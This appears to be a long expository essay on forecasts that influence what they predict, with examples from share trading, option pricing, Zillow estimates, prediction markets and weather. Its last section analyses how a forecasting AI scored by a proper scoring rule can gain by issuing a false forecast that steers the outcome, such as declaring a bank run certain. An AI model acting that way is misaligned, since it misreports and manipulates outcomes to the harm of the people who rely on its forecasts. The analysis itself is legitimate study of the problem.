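Suppose sellers of a thinly traded share offer 1,000 shares at $10.00, another 1,000 at $10.01, and so on. A model forecasts that the last trade before noon will be at $10.05 or more. With the same model and the same market, whether the forecast is right can depend on how many shares the model's owner buys just before noon. If the owner buys 100, the last trade is at $10.00 and the forecast is wrong, but an order for 6,000 uses up six levels of offers, which brings the last trade to $10.05 and makes the forecast right.

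Making a forecast come true this way usually costs money. The 6,000 shares cost $10.025 each on average, so if new sellers bring the price back to $10.00, the owner loses $150 by selling at that price. But a side bet that pays $1,000 if the noon price is at least $10.05 would more than cover the loss.

A fund can measure its own effect on prices by ignoring some of its forecasts at random. Suppose prices rise by 0.2 percent in the hour after forecasts it ignores and by 0.5 percent after forecasts it trades on. Its orders then account for 0.3 percentage points of the rise. The result applies only to orders of that size. The fund also must not spend the money it holds back on similar shares, because that would raise prices in the comparison group.

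### What market tests can establish

The influence of published price forecasts is harder to test. A dating site can show two couples different match scores, but a share has one price, which everyone who trades it helps to set. Other shares make poor controls because traders move money between them, causing the same interference that spoils tests on individual drivers. The same news also reaches both forecasters and traders. If a company reports strong sales at 9:00, an analyst raises a forecast at 9:05 and the price climbs at 9:10, the sales report may have caused both changes.

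An event study measures how far a price moves around an announcement, beyond what the wider market would lead one to expect. The abnormal return is

AR = R − (a + bRₘ),

where R is the share's return, Rₘ is the market's return, and a and b describe how the two moved together beforehand. If a is zero, b is 1.2, the market rises by 1 percent and the share rises by 3 percent, the abnormal return is 1.8 percent. For a share whose abnormal returns typically vary by 2 percentage points a day, that could easily be chance. An average of 1.8 percent over 100 unrelated announcements could not, since its standard error would be only 0.2 points.

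Averaging doesn't remove the effect of news that regularly arrives with the forecasts. Measuring returns over minutes instead of days helps, provided the news and the forecast don't come out in the same minute. Even when news is ruled out, the result doesn't show why the forecast moved the price. Traders may have learned something true about the company from the forecast, or they may simply have rushed to buy. If the price falls back over the next few weeks, the second explanation becomes more likely.

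A delay between making a forecast and publishing it can separate prediction from influence. If a research firm finishes its forecasts on Monday but its printer releases them on Thursday, readers cannot have caused any price movement before Thursday. This works only if nobody leaks the forecasts and the length of the delay is unrelated to their content.

Choosing by lottery which forecasts to publish would keep news from biasing the comparison, because news would be equally common in both groups. The groups could still interfere with each other. If readers sold shares whose forecasts were unpublished to buy shares whose forecasts were published, the comparison would correctly show that publication had an effect but would overstate the rise, just as using road B as the control overstated the delay on road A.

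### Stock-return predictors after publication

Many finance papers report that some trait of a company, such as its size or its recent share price, predicts its later returns. McLean and Pontiff (2016), in *Does Academic Research Destroy Stock Return Predictability?*, used the delay between research and publication to test whether such reports weaken the patterns they describe. They collected 97 predictors from 80 studies. For most predictors, they calculated the return from buying the fifth of shares with the highest predicted returns and betting against the fifth with the lowest.

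They compared three periods: the years the original researchers had studied, the years between the end of that sample and publication (56 months on average), and the years after publication. The average monthly return was 0.582 percent in the first period, 0.402 percent in the second and 0.264 percent in the third. In a regression that compared each predictor with its own earlier returns, the monthly return was 0.150 percentage points (26 percent) lower in the second period than in the first, and 0.337 percentage points (58 percent) lower in the third.

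The middle period matters because rival explanations imply different declines there.

| Explanation | Decline before publication (points a month) | Decline after publication (points a month) |
|---|---|---|
| The original pattern was a statistical accident | 0.582 | 0.582 |
| The pattern was a real pricing error, and readers removed it | About 0 | 0.582 |
| The pattern was real, and readers did nothing about it | 0 | 0 |
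| McLean and Pontiff's estimates | 0.150 | 0.337 |

Researchers who search through many predictors will find some that worked only by luck, and these stop working as soon as the sample ends. McLean and Pontiff therefore treat the 26 percent decline as the most that statistical bias can explain. Bias may explain less than that, since some traders read working papers before journals publish them. They attribute the remaining decline, at least 32 percent (58 minus 26), to publication.

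That subtraction is valid only if nothing else weakened the predictors around the time of publication. Trading has become cheaper over the decades, for example, which would make pricing errors disappear faster even if no one published them. The estimates held up when McLean and Pontiff allowed for a general trend over time. They also found signs of people trading on the papers. Trading in the relevant shares increased after publication, and returns fell most where the shares were easy to trade. A newly published predictor's returns also began to move more closely with those of other published predictors and less closely with those of unpublished ones, which luck in the original sample would not explain.

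Unpublished predictors found by mechanically searching through data kept about 51 percent of their original return after the sample ended, compared with 53 percent for published predictors. If both kinds fade about equally, publication may explain less of the decline than the subtraction suggests. But traders may also have found the unpublished patterns, in which case trading would have weakened both kinds. *Why and how systematic strategies decay* reports that a predictor's year of publication alone explains 30 percent of the differences in how much risk-adjusted performance falls. This result is also ambiguous. Later predictors could do worse because more money is now traded on published research, or because researchers now search harder for patterns. Publication probably has some influence on returns, but the 32 percent figure depends heavily on how the same predictors would have performed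 if they had stayed unpublished.

### The option-pricing formula

An option is the right to buy or sell something, such as a share, at a set price on or before a set date. In 1973 Fischer Black and Myron Scholes, and separately Robert Merton, published a theory of what an option should cost. The only input to their formula that a trader can't look up is the share's volatility, a measure of how much its price will fluctuate before the option expires. The first modern options exchange opened in Chicago the same year, and over the next decade and a half prices there came to match the formula closely.

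MacKenzie and Millo (2003), in *Constructing a market, performing theory*, argued that option prices came to fit the formula because markets had changed in ways that made the theory's assumptions more accurate, and because traders had used the theory to look for mispriced options. When traders buy options that cost less than the formula implies and sell those that cost more, they push both prices towards the formula's. The usual explanation would be that the formula described options correctly.

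Donald MacKenzie (2006) developed the argument in *An Engine, Not a Camera*, but he doesn't claim that an authoritative formula can move prices to whatever level it gives. If Black and Scholes had made an algebraic slip and published a formula that gave double the right price, he argues, traders who relied on it would have lost money and dropped it. He also accepts that a movement of prices towards the formula is consistent with influence but doesn't prove it, because other things changed in the same years.

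Use of the formula may also have helped make it less accurate. Portfolio insurance, a strategy based on the formula, required investors to sell more share-index futures (contracts to trade the index later at a price fixed now) as prices fell. This was harmless while few investors did it, but on October 19, 1987, many did, which probably worsened a crash in which the Dow Jones index lost 22.6 percent in a day. *Counterperformativity*, by MacKenzie and Bamford, uses the crash as its main example of hedging that disturbs the market for the underlying shares until they no longer behave as the model assumes. Since then, option prices have persistently departed from the formula in a pattern called the volatility skew, in which options to trade the same share at different prices imply different volatilities.

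Historians have tested MacKenzie's account by looking at options sold long before the formula existed. *Option markets and implied volatility* (Mixon, 2009) compares American share options from the 1870s with modern ones, using implied volatility, which is the volatility that makes the formula give the price traders paid. Most of the patterns, including the skew, were the same in both periods. But for a share with an actual volatility of 30 percent, the typical implied volatility was 54 percent in the 1870s and 36 percent on a modern exchange, so options had become much cheaper and closer to the prices the formula gives.

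Mixon found that this gap narrowed as soon as the Chicago exchange opened, and attributes the change more to the exchange than to the formula. An exchange brings many buyers and sellers together, and competition alone could have lowered the high prices that dealers used to charge. But the formula and the exchange appeared in the same year, so timing can't fully separate their effects. Some of the first traders on the exchange may already have been using the formula.

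Other early prices were closer to the Black–Scholes formula's. Chambers and Saleuddin (2019), in *Commodity Option Pricing Efficiency Before Black Scholes Merton*, examined the options on metals that the economist John Maynard Keynes bought between 1921 and 1931. The options' prices differed from the formula's by an average of 15 percent, about the same as in modern markets. Moore and Juh (2006), in *Derivative Pricing 60 Years before Black–Scholes*, concluded from prices in Johannesburg between 1908 and 1922 that investors there already understood intuitively how to value such contracts. Traders could therefore get near the formula's prices without it, so a close match in Chicago is weak evidence that the formula caused anything. These studies don't rule out an effect in Chicago, since Keynes's dealers worked in a different market, where betting on a fall was easier than with shares.

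*On Performativity (2017)* goes further and argues that the formula never became self-fulfilling, citing the 1987 crash as proof that the financial world never fitted the theory. The crash is better evidence against a permanent effect than against a temporary one, because a forecast can move prices towards itself for fourteen years and then stop doing so.

### Zillow's estimates of house prices

Houses are easier to study than shares because each house has its own forecast. The American property website Zillow publishes an estimate, called the Zestimate, of the market value of each of about 104 million homes. Zestimates correlate with sale prices, but they would do so even if buyers and sellers ignored them, because estimates and prices both depend on the features of the house.

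Accuracy is an especially poor guide to whether a forecast can influence these prices. In 2022 Zillow reported a median error of 1.9 percent for homes on the market and 6.9 percent for other homes. Part of the difference is because Zillow revises its estimate when the seller announces an asking price, so the price influences the forecast.

In *Does Human-algorithm Feedback Loop Lead To Error Propagation?*, Fu, Jin and Liu (2023) looked for changes in Zestimates that were unrelated to changes in the houses themselves. They collected data on about 800,000 homes in Austin, Boston and Pittsburgh roughly every two weeks from March 2019. Zillow made major changes to its algorithm in April, June and October of that year, and the estimates for most homes jumped.

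They used these changes as an instrumental variable. Suppose an update gives more weight to a second bathroom, so estimates for two-bathroom homes rise by 3 percent relative to the rest. If sellers ignore Zestimates, the asking prices of two-bathroom homes should not change relative to those of other homes. If they rise just after the update, the higher estimates probably caused the rise. The method fails if people happened to start valuing second bathrooms more at the same time, so the researchers repeated the analysis using only about a month on either side of each update.

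A 1 percent higher Zestimate before a home went on sale raised the asking price by 0.73 percent, or 0.58 percent in the shorter periods. Among homes with the same asking price, a 1 percent higher Zestimate raised the sale price by 0.08 percent. For a $300,000 home, an extra $3,000 on the estimate would add about $2,200 to the asking price. If the asking price stayed fixed, the extra $3,000 would add about $240 to the sale price.

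The second result is much less certain than the first. It comes from 1,059 sales in Boston and Pittsburgh, and its 95 percent confidence interval runs from roughly 0.005 to 0.16 percent. The effect became smaller and less significant when the researchers left out the June update. The estimate also omits any influence that reaches the sale price through the asking price, which may be the main route. *Algorithmic Outputs as Information Source* (Yu, 2020), a separate study of 120,482 sales around Philadelphia, also found that sale prices respond to outside shocks to the Zestimate.

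Anyone repeating this work needs estimates that were saved when Zillow originally showed them. Zillow's pages graph each home's past Zestimates, but the company calculates those values with its current algorithm. Fu and colleagues point out that the recalculated values can be very different from what buyers and sellers saw.

Sale prices become data for later estimates, so an error in an estimate could in principle reinforce itself. Malik and Manzoor (2023), in *Does Machine Learning Amplify Pricing Errors in the Housing Market?*, modeled this loop mathematically, with displayed estimates anchoring the sale prices that later train the algorithm. Fu and colleagues simulated the loop using their own estimates of each effect. When they raised the Zestimates of 10,000 imaginary homes by an average of 20 percent, prices jumped and then returned to normal over about 60 weeks. The error shrank with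 each round because each step passed on only part of it. For example, if a 20 percent error raises asking prices by about 15 percent, the next estimates follow those prices only in part.

The second way a forecast can affect a price is through companies that buy houses based on their own valuations. Xie and Li (2023), in *Dance with Algorithms*, compared places that these companies entered at different times and estimated that their arrival raised local prices by 4.1 percent. This comparison would overstate the effect if the companies chose places where prices were about to rise. *The Market Effects of Algorithms* partly avoids this problem by using the dates when counties digitized their paper housing records, which made algorithmic valuation cheaper. Investors using algorithms then entered those counties and mostly bought minority-owned homes, whose average sale price rose by 5 percent.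 Both studies measure the combined effect of the buyers and their money, so neither shows what would happen if a company changed a single valuation.

### Prediction markets: the event, the price and the record

A prediction market sells contracts that pay a fixed sum, usually $1, if a stated event happens. If a contract costs 60 cents, traders as a group think the event is about 60 percent likely. Someone who wants to profit dishonestly can try to change the event, the contract's price, or the record that the market uses to decide who won. A model that can influence one of these may not be able to influence the others, so its developer needs to know which one it is forecasting.

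The clearest case of a prediction market changing the event it forecast involved the cryptocurrency company Coinbase. Traders on the two largest prediction markets, Kalshi and Polymarket, had bet on which words its executives would say on a call with investors on October 30, 2025. At the end of the call, chief executive Brian Armstrong said he had been following the bets and read out the words that had not yet been said, including "Bitcoin" and "staking". The bets were small, totaling around $84,000, and Armstrong later described his remark as a spontaneous joke. He was responding to the existence of the bets, so a price of 40 cents instead of 60 might have made no difference.

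A Polymarket contract on whether Russia would capture the Ukrainian town of Myrnohrad depended on a map published by the Institute for the Study of War, an American research organisation. On the night the contract was due to settle, the map briefly showed a Russian advance there. The institute then announced that someone had made an unauthorised edit, which its staff had removed by the next morning. It didn't mention betting, and the timing alone doesn't prove a motive. The edit changed the map without changing the fighting, so a model that forecast the fighting would have had a different target from one that forecast the map.

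The people who interpret a record can change the result too. Polymarket sends disputed contracts to a vote among holders of a digital token called UMA. In March 2025, these holders voted to settle a contract worth about $7 million as though Ukraine had agreed to a minerals deal with the United States, before it had done so. News reports attributed about a quarter of the votes to a single holder.

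Well-timed bets are weaker evidence of influence than any of these cases, because inside knowledge can produce the same trading record. In January 2026, a new Polymarket account made more than $400,000 by betting that Nicolás Maduro would lose power in Venezuela, shortly before American forces captured him. The suspicion is that the trader knew about the raid in advance, not that the bets caused it. Distinguishing inside knowledge from influence requires evidence about what the trader did outside the market.

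Influence on prices is the easiest of the three to test, because an experimenter can place orders at random. In *How Manipulable Are Prediction Markets?* (2025), Itzhak Rasooly and Roberto Rozzi made trades that randomly pushed prices up or down in 817 markets, then recorded the prices every hour. The effects faded but were still visible after 60 days. Because the direction was random, news cannot explain the difference between markets pushed up and markets pushed down. Markets with more traders, or with an outside source of probabilities to compare against, were harder to move. The experiment shows that an order can influence a forecast of next month's price, but not that it influenced the events the market was predicting.

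### AI trading agents

Most public tests of AI systems as traders measure profit and give the systems little chance to influence prices. Prophet Arena, a project at the University of Chicago, calculates what language models would have earned by betting at the prices quoted on prediction markets. Because the bets are imaginary and use up no offers, the calculation assumes that they would not move prices. In autumn 2025 the company Nof1 gave six models $10,000 each in real money to trade cryptocurrency contracts, and two of them made a profit. Orders of that size hardly move prices in the large cryptocurrency markets where the models traded, but they could in a thinly traded prediction market.

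The number of agents matters as much as the size of each one's orders. Suppose 1,000 customers run copies of the same model, and each copy decides to buy six of the shares in the earlier example. One such order alone would leave the price at $10.00. Together the copies buy 6,000 shares and push the price to $10.05, just as the single large order did. A developer who tested the model by randomly cancelling one customer's order would find no influence, because the other 999 orders would still push the price to $10.05.

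As with traffic, the developer would have to stop all the copies from trading at the same time, either in randomly chosen markets or at randomly chosen times. Contracts on the same event would have to be in the same group, since an agent barred from one could buy another and move both prices. If rival companies' agents rely on similar models, the test would miss part of the combined effect, because the rivals would keep trading in both groups.

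## Weather forecasts: what would show that a target cannot be influenced

A test can miss a forecast's influence on its target. For example, a test on one trading agent would miss the combined effect of 1,000 copies. To say that a forecast cannot influence its target, a developer therefore needs a reason to think that no influence exists. That reason is strongest for weather. An app's forecast for tomorrow has no plausible effect on whether it rains, although it may affect how many flights an airline cancels, how much electricity people use and how many people die of heat.

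AI models now produce many of these forecasts. Google's *Introducing WeatherNext 3, our most advanced and accurate global weather AI model* (2026) describes a model that makes a new global forecast every hour, partly from live satellite images, and supplies weather information to Google Search, Google Maps and the Gemini app. The European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts (ECMWF) runs an AI system called AIFS alongside its physics-based system, the IFS, and put the second version of AIFS into operation in May (ECMWF, 2026). According to Google DeepMind's *AI model achieves breakthrough in forecasting cyclones* (2026), the company's AI forecasts can give an extra day of warning. That gives people time to leave but doesn't affect the cyclone.

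### Temperature forecasts and deaths

The best evidence that weather forecasts change human outcomes comes from forecast errors. *Fatal Errors* (Shrader, Bakkensen and Lemoine, 2023) compares days in the same American counties that had similar temperatures but different errors in the National Weather Service's day-ahead forecast. It covers 13.6 million county-days from April 2005 to July 2017, controls for rainfall, the date and each county's seasonal patterns, and counts deaths on the day itself and the next five days.

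On days forecast to average above 30°C, each degree by which the forecast was too low added 0.073 deaths per 100,000 people (95 percent confidence interval about 0.016 to 0.130), or about 0.7 deaths in a county of a million. On these days, forecasts that were too high had no detectable effect. When the forecast was below freezing, the pattern reversed, and each degree by which it was too high added 0.013 deaths per 100,000.

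Shrader and colleagues estimate that halving the typical forecast error would save about 2,200 lives a year in the United States. Only about 46 of these would be saved on the hottest days, because an average year has just six such days. They also found signs that people act on forecasts. With the actual temperature held fixed, a forecast one degree higher for the hottest days reduced leisure time by 40 minutes and raised household electricity use by 0.14 percent.

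The forecast errors were not randomly assigned, so the comparison assumes that, after the regression adjusts for measured weather, bad forecasts don't tend to coincide with anything else that kills people. Adding humidity, wind and air pollution to the regression barely changed the results. A weaker point is that the main analysis grouped actual temperatures into five-degree bands. Within a band, days with forecasts that were too low tend to be hotter, so the heat itself could explain some of the deaths. With one-degree bands, the effect of forecasts that were too low shrank and the effect of forecasts that were too high grew, while the average stayed the same. The evidence that forecast errors cause deaths is therefore stronger than the evidence about whether the harm comes from forecasts that are too low or too high.

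*Weather forecasts become more important for reducing mortality as the climate warms* (Shrader, Thies and colleagues, 2026) repeated the analysis with deaths up to 2022 and again found that more people died on hot days when the forecast was too cool. Both studies used forecasts issued by government meteorologists, so neither measures the effect of an AI model's forecasts. But people who cancel a bike ride because of a forecast would probably do so whatever kind of model produced it.

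Some systems forecast deaths from heat. *Heat-related mortality in Europe during 2024 and health emergency forecasting* (2025) assesses such early-warning systems, using death records from 654 regions in 32 European countries. If health services respond to a warning by checking on frail people, fewer will die than the system forecast. Those checks would not affect the accuracy of a temperature forecast for the same day.

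### No physical path

The usual argument that a forecast can't affect tomorrow's rain is that nothing its readers do could matter to the atmosphere. The energies involved support this. When enough water vapour condenses to drop 10 millimetres of rain on 1,000 square kilometres, about the area of a large city, it releases about 7 terawatt-hours of heat, equal to more than half the electricity the United States uses in a day.

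Confidence that forecasts don't cause rain comes from physics, and an experiment would be a poor substitute. Suppose it rains on 30 percent of days in a town, and a developer tosses a coin each morning to decide whether to publish a forecast of rain. To rule out an effect larger than one percentage point, the developer would need about 16,000 days with the forecast and 16,000 without it, or 88 years in all, even if it rained equally often on both.

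A weather forecast has practically no effect on the probability of rain weeks later, even though the atmosphere is chaotic. Tiny disturbances in the air grow until they alter the weather, so someone who stays indoors because of a forecast could change whether it rains on a particular day next month. But the change in their movements is about as likely to prevent rain as to cause it.

Arguing that a forecast cannot influence the weather assumes that the developer has thought of every path by which it could. Comparing energies rules out changing the weather by force, but not triggering something that was nearly ready to happen. In cloud seeding, aircraft or ground generators release particles such as silver iodide into suitable clouds to encourage rain or snow. Suppose a water authority seeds the clouds over a valley whenever a model forecasts at least a 60 percent chance of rain, and that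 seeding raises the chance by five percentage points. The forecast is then self-fulfilling, because raising it from 59 to 60 percent triggers seeding and makes rain more likely, though raising it from 20 to 40 percent has no effect.

Only the forecast that the authority consults has this influence, and only in that valley. If the authority consults only ECMWF's forecast, Google's forecast for the same valley does not affect the rain, even if the two are identical. The developer of the forecast that triggers seeding could estimate the effect with a regression discontinuity at 60 percent, although there may be too few suitable days to detect it.

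### Outcomes that are already fixed

If a model estimates at 9:00 how much rain fell overnight, before anyone has read the rain gauge, its estimate can't affect the rainfall, but it can affect the reading. An observer who expects 20 millimetres because of the estimate may recheck a gauge that shows 2 but accept one that shows 18. A person with money on the result could pour water into the gauge, much as someone altered the map that a prediction market relied on. The target is therefore free from influence only if the forecast can affect neither the rainfall nor the record of it.

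Weather services deliberately build forecasts into some of their records. ECMWF's *From observations to forecasts* (2026) explains that the centre estimates the current state of the atmosphere by combining observations with a short-range forecast. The result, called an analysis, is the starting point for the next forecast. In a much simplified version, the analysis might give the forecast a weight of 0.3 and a thermometer reading a weight of 0.7. If the thermometer reads 22°C, a forecast of 20°C produces an analysis of 21.4°C, and a forecast of 24°C produces one of 22.6°C. The forecast pulls the recorded temperature towards itself without changing the temperature of the air.

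This matters because forecasters often use the analysis to judge accuracy. In *Adapting the AIFS for 50r1*, Chantry, Clare and colleagues (2026) treated the analysis as the truth when they compared the new version of AIFS with the old one. ECMWF had just changed how the IFS represents snow on sea ice, which changed the analysis. When they judged each version against the analysis it started from, the new version's temperature errors were up to 30 percent larger in parts of the Arctic. The increase was less evident when they compared the forecasts with observations.

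ECMWF's analysis includes a short-range forecast from the IFS, so an IFS forecast can influence the analysis it is scored against, but an AIFS forecast for the same place and time can't unless ECMWF starts feeding it into the analysis. Scoring both against thermometer readings that no forecast has adjusted would avoid this problem. ECMWF is also testing AI-DOP, a model that forecasts directly from observations, without an analysis.

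Even without such feedback, "rainfall" can mean several quantities. Google reports that WeatherNext 3 improved a standard error score for rain forecasts by up to 60 percent against a satellite-based record, 30 percent against a second record, MRMS, and 10 percent against rain gauges. Google trained the model on the satellite-based record, which may explain part of the difference. Someone who promises that a forecast can't influence rainfall should say which of these records will be used to measure it.

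### Sealed forecasts

A developer can also prevent influence by sealing a forecast, which means keeping it from everyone until the outcome is recorded. To prove later that the forecast is unaltered, the developer can publish a hash, a short code computed from the forecast's text. Anyone can check the text against the code afterwards, but recovering the text from the code is impractical.

Sealing works only if nothing leaks. The hash can reveal a forecast that has few possible values. If the text must be either "rain" or "no rain", a reader can compute both hashes and see which matches. Adding a long random string to the text before hashing it prevents this. Other leaks are harder to stop. An employee may mention the forecast to a friend, or a scheduling program may read it from a shared database without anyone noticing.

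One check is to add a small random number to each sealed forecast, as developers can with live predictions. If hot days whose forecasts received larger random numbers have fewer deaths than chance would explain, someone or something has been acting on the forecasts.

Sealing also shows nothing about the same forecast once it is public. A sealed forecast of next week's heat deaths can't prevent any of them, but the same forecast on the evening news might. This makes sealing expensive for the forecasts that help people most. (A later section covers AI systems scored only on answers that nobody read.)

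### Effects too small to matter

Sometimes a forecast influences its target, but only very slightly. The electricity result in *Fatal Errors* implies that a temperature forecast can affect the temperature itself, because air conditioners pump heat into the street. Suppose all the air conditioning in a city makes its evenings 1°C warmer, and a hotter forecast leads people to use it 1 percent more. The forecast then warms the evening by about 0.01°C, which would rarely change the reading on a thermometer that rounds to the nearest tenth of a degree.

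Whether that is negligible depends on the target. If forecasts are typically wrong by 1°C and the temperature has a 50% chance of passing a given level, an extra 0.01°C raises that chance by 0.4 percentage points. If the level is 5°C higher, the change is far too small to notice.

This assumes that people will keep using the forecast as they do now. If software in every home starts cooling rooms before a hot evening and raises air conditioning use by 20 percent, the warming grows to 0.2°C and the change in probability grows to about 8 percentage points.

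Evidence is mixed on whether people are relying more on weather forecasts. Shrader, Thies and colleagues found no trend in the effect of forecast errors on deaths over their study period, although smartphones spread in those years. In an interview for Columbia SIPA's *SIPA Report Finds that Better Weather Forecasts Will Save More Lives* (2026), Thies said that people might rely on forecasts much more as forecasts improve. That could save more lives or make the rare mistake more dangerous.

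### Rainfall as a check on the test

An outcome that a forecast can't influence is useful for checking tests that look for influence on other outcomes. Epidemiologists call such an outcome a negative-control outcome. The treatment can't affect it, but the suspected confounders can, so a test that finds a treatment effect on it must be faulty.

If an airline cancels 6 percent of its flights on days with a rain forecast and 2 percent on other days, the four-point difference is no evidence that the forecast influences cancellations. The same comparison would also suggest that forecasts cause rain. If it rains on 80 percent of the days with a rain forecast and 10 percent of the others, the difference is 70 points, but it comes from the clouds rather than the forecast.

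The airline could instead show the forecast to its schedulers on 200 randomly chosen days and hide it on another 200. Rain should then be about equally common in both groups. If it rains on 40 percent of the days with the forecast and 25 percent of the days without it, the difference is unlikely to be due to chance. Perhaps staff ignored the random assignment and switched the display on whenever the sky looked dark.

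Rainfall would probably expose a problem in the mortality studies too, if they had not already allowed for it. Unexpected cloud can cool a day and bring rain, so forecasts that were too warm would appear to cause rain. Those studies could also use deaths that occurred before the forecast came out as a control. If the error in Tuesday's forecast, issued on Monday, is related to deaths on the previous Saturday, the forecast can't be the reason. A long heatwave that forecasters underestimated from the start could explain the relationship.

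Passing the check doesn't prove that a test is sound. Holidays affect flights but not rain, so a test could pass on rainfall and still confuse the effect of forecasts on flights with the effect of holidays. A sound test will also fail by chance about one time in 20 at the 5 percent significance level. The control must be something forecasts cannot influence, which rules out rainfall in a valley where forecasts trigger cloud seeding, or temperatures from an analysis that uses the forecast as an input.

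### The time horizon and the wording

Forecasts may influence weather decades from now, even if they cannot influence tomorrow's. Perdomo gives climate forecasts as an example of predictions that shape policy and, through it, later weather. If projections of severe warming persuade governments to cut emissions, they are partly self-defeating. Nobody can measure the size of this effect by experiment, because there is no comparable world in which governments received different projections.

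Climate scientists avoid much of the difficulty by stating in advance what emissions they assume. In the scenarios that Shrader, Thies and colleagues used, the contiguous United States warms by 1.6, 2.7 or 3.8°C by the end of the century. Like a medical forecast for a stated treatment, such a projection stays correct even if it leads governments to choose different emissions. It could still be wrong if they did something the scenario left out, such as spraying particles into the upper atmosphere to reflect sunlight.

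| Target | Forecast and its use | Can the forecast influence the target? |
|---|---|---|
| Rain falling tomorrow | Public forecast, no cloud seeding | No plausible path |
| Rain falling tomorrow | Forecast that triggers cloud seeding | Yes, if seeding works |
| Tomorrow's temperature in ECMWF's analysis | IFS forecast that goes into the analysis | Yes, through the record |
| Tomorrow's temperature in ECMWF's analysis | AIFS forecast that does not | Only through tiny effects such as waste heat |
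| Deaths on a hot day | Public temperature forecast | Yes |
| Deaths on a hot day | Forecast sealed until the deaths are on record | No, unless it leaks |
| Average temperature in 2095 | Published climate projection | Possibly, through policy |
| Average temperature in 2095 under stated emissions | Published climate projection | Not by changing emissions |

A label such as "weather" or "health" is therefore too broad to show whether an AI system can influence what it forecasts. A developer who claims that it cannot should write down the exact target, the record that will be used to check the forecast, the time horizon and everyone who uses the forecast. If a water authority later buys a rainfall forecast to schedule its cloud-seeding flights, the claim no longer holds for the places where those aircraft fly.

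## When a forecasting AI gains by influencing the answer

People act more readily on forecasts they trust, so a forecaster that becomes more accurate may also become more influential. AI systems now forecast about as well as professionals. *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) compared a team of ten professional forecasters from the website Metaculus with a team of the ten best AI systems. The professionals led by 0.26 points per question, a gap that chance could easily produce (p = 0.935), whereas about a year earlier the professionals had led by 20 points. Four of the ten professionals still beat every individual AI system.

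Other comparisons give similar results. The Forecasting Research Institute, which runs the ForecastBench test questions, concluded in July 2026 that AI models had probably caught up with superforecasters, people with exceptional forecasting records. De Neufville (2026), in *Tetlock Among the Machines*, reported that AI agents held five of the top ten places in a Metaculus tournament that August, a year after writing that language models couldn't compete with the best human forecasters. AI forecasts are also much cheaper. Alexander (2026), in *The AI Forecasting Agenda*, points out that a team of superforecasters costs thousands of dollars and takes weeks to answer a question.

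A contest entry is unlikely to change the event it forecasts, so these results don't show how the same systems would behave if their answers could change the outcome. That depends partly on whether changing the outcome would improve their scores.

### A false forecast with a better score

A proper scoring rule is a formula under which an honest forecast scores best in expectation, provided that the forecast has no influence. Squared error is one example. If a borrower defaults with probability q, a forecast of f has an expected loss of

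q(1 − f)² + (1 − q)f² = q − 2qf + f².

When q is fixed, the loss is lowest at f = q. But in world B, the imaginary bank where higher forecasts lead to higher interest rates, q is 0.05 + 0.5f. Substituting this gives

(0.05 + 0.5f) − 2f(0.05 + 0.5f) + f² = 0.05 + 0.4f.

The f² terms cancel, so the loss falls steadily as the forecast falls. We can see why by splitting the loss into (q − f)², which measures how wrong the forecast is, and q(1 − q), which measures how unpredictable the outcome is.

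| Forecast | Actual probability of default | Loss from error | Loss from unpredictability | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.05 | 0.0025 | 0.0475 | 0.05 |
| 0.10 | 0.10 | 0 | 0.09 | 0.09 |
| 0.20 | 0.15 | 0.0025 | 0.1275 | 0.13 |

The only honest forecast is 0.10, the fixed point. Forecasting zero instead adds 0.0025 to the loss because the forecast is wrong, but subtracts 0.0425 because it makes default easier to predict.

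Here the false forecast happens to help borrowers. As with credit scores, it hurts them where default is more likely than not. If a forecast of f made the probability of default 0.45 + 0.5f, the honest forecast would be 0.9. A forecast of 1 would raise the default rate from 90 to 95 percent and still score better.

The size of the AI's misreport depends on the scoring rule. The logarithmic rule scores a forecast by the logarithm of the probability it gave to what happened, so a forecast that calls an event impossible takes an infinite loss if the event occurs. In world B the best-scoring forecast under this rule is about 2 percent, and about 6 percent of borrowers then default.

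### Why proper scoring rules fail under influence

In *Incentivizing honest performative predictions with proper scoring rules*, Oesterheld, Treutlein and colleagues (2023) proved that for every strictly proper scoring rule, there are situations with exactly one fixed point where another forecast scores better than the fixed point.

The reason is clearest for an event that either happens or doesn't. Let G(f) be the expected score of an honest forecast f. Any proper scoring rule with a smooth G gives a forecast f, for an event of probability q, an expected score of

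G(f) + G′(f)(q − f).

Now let the probability depend on the forecast, so that q = R(f). The rate at which the expected score changes with f is

G″(f)(R(f) − f) + G′(f)R′(f).

At a fixed point R(f) = f, so the first term is zero. For a fixed point between 0 and 1 to be the best forecast, the second term must be zero too. Either R′(f) = 0, so small changes in the forecast have no effect there, or G′(f) = 0, which for squared error happens only at a probability of one half. In world B, at the honest forecast of 0.10, G′ is −0.8 and R′ is 0.5. The score therefore falls by 0.4 per unit increase in the forecast, which matches the loss of 0.05 + 0.4f.

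Oesterheld and colleagues showed that, leaving aside forecasts of exactly 0 or 1, the best forecast is almost never a fixed point if R is drawn at random from a broad class of smooth functions.

The same expression shows how wrong the best forecast will be. If it lies between 0 and 1, the rate of change there is zero, so

|R(f) − f| = |R′(f)| × |G′(f)| / G″(f).

For squared error, the last fraction equals the distance of f from one half, so weak influence leads to small errors. If borrowers default with probability 0.20 + 0.2f, the honest forecast is 25 percent. The best-scoring forecast is about 17 percent, which leads to a default rate of about 23 percent and lowers the forecaster's expected loss only from 0.188 to 0.183.

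Oesterheld and colleagues also simulated forecasts over five possible outcomes, with 948 randomly generated responses to the forecast. They measured error as the straight-line distance between the forecast probabilities and the actual ones. The best-scoring forecasts had an average error of 0.10 and a median error of 0.08. The responses were simple linear formulas, so these figures are only a rough guide to real forecasts.

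Some situations have several fixed points, and then honesty alone doesn't determine the forecast. In an example from the same paper, a newspaper's AI forecasts whether a bank will suffer a run, and readers decide whether to withdraw their money. The probability of a run is

R(f) = f − 1.5(f − 0.1)(f − 0.6)(f − 0.9),

so forecasts of 10, 60 and 90 percent would all come true. Under squared error, they compare as follows.

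| Forecast of a bank run | Actual probability | Expected loss |
|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.09 |
| 0.60 | 0.60 | 0.24 |
| 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.09 |
| 1.00 | 0.946 | 0.054 |

Forecasting that the run is certain has the lowest loss of any forecast, honest or not, and makes the run almost certain. An AI that considered only honest forecasts would score equally well by forecasting a 10 percent or a 90 percent chance of a run.

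### Restoring honesty

If a developer knows a limit on how strongly forecasts affect an event with two outcomes, they can choose a scoring rule that makes the best forecast as close to honest as they want. One way is to let G′(f) grow as e^(kf). The fraction in the error formula is then 1/k, so a large k makes the error small.

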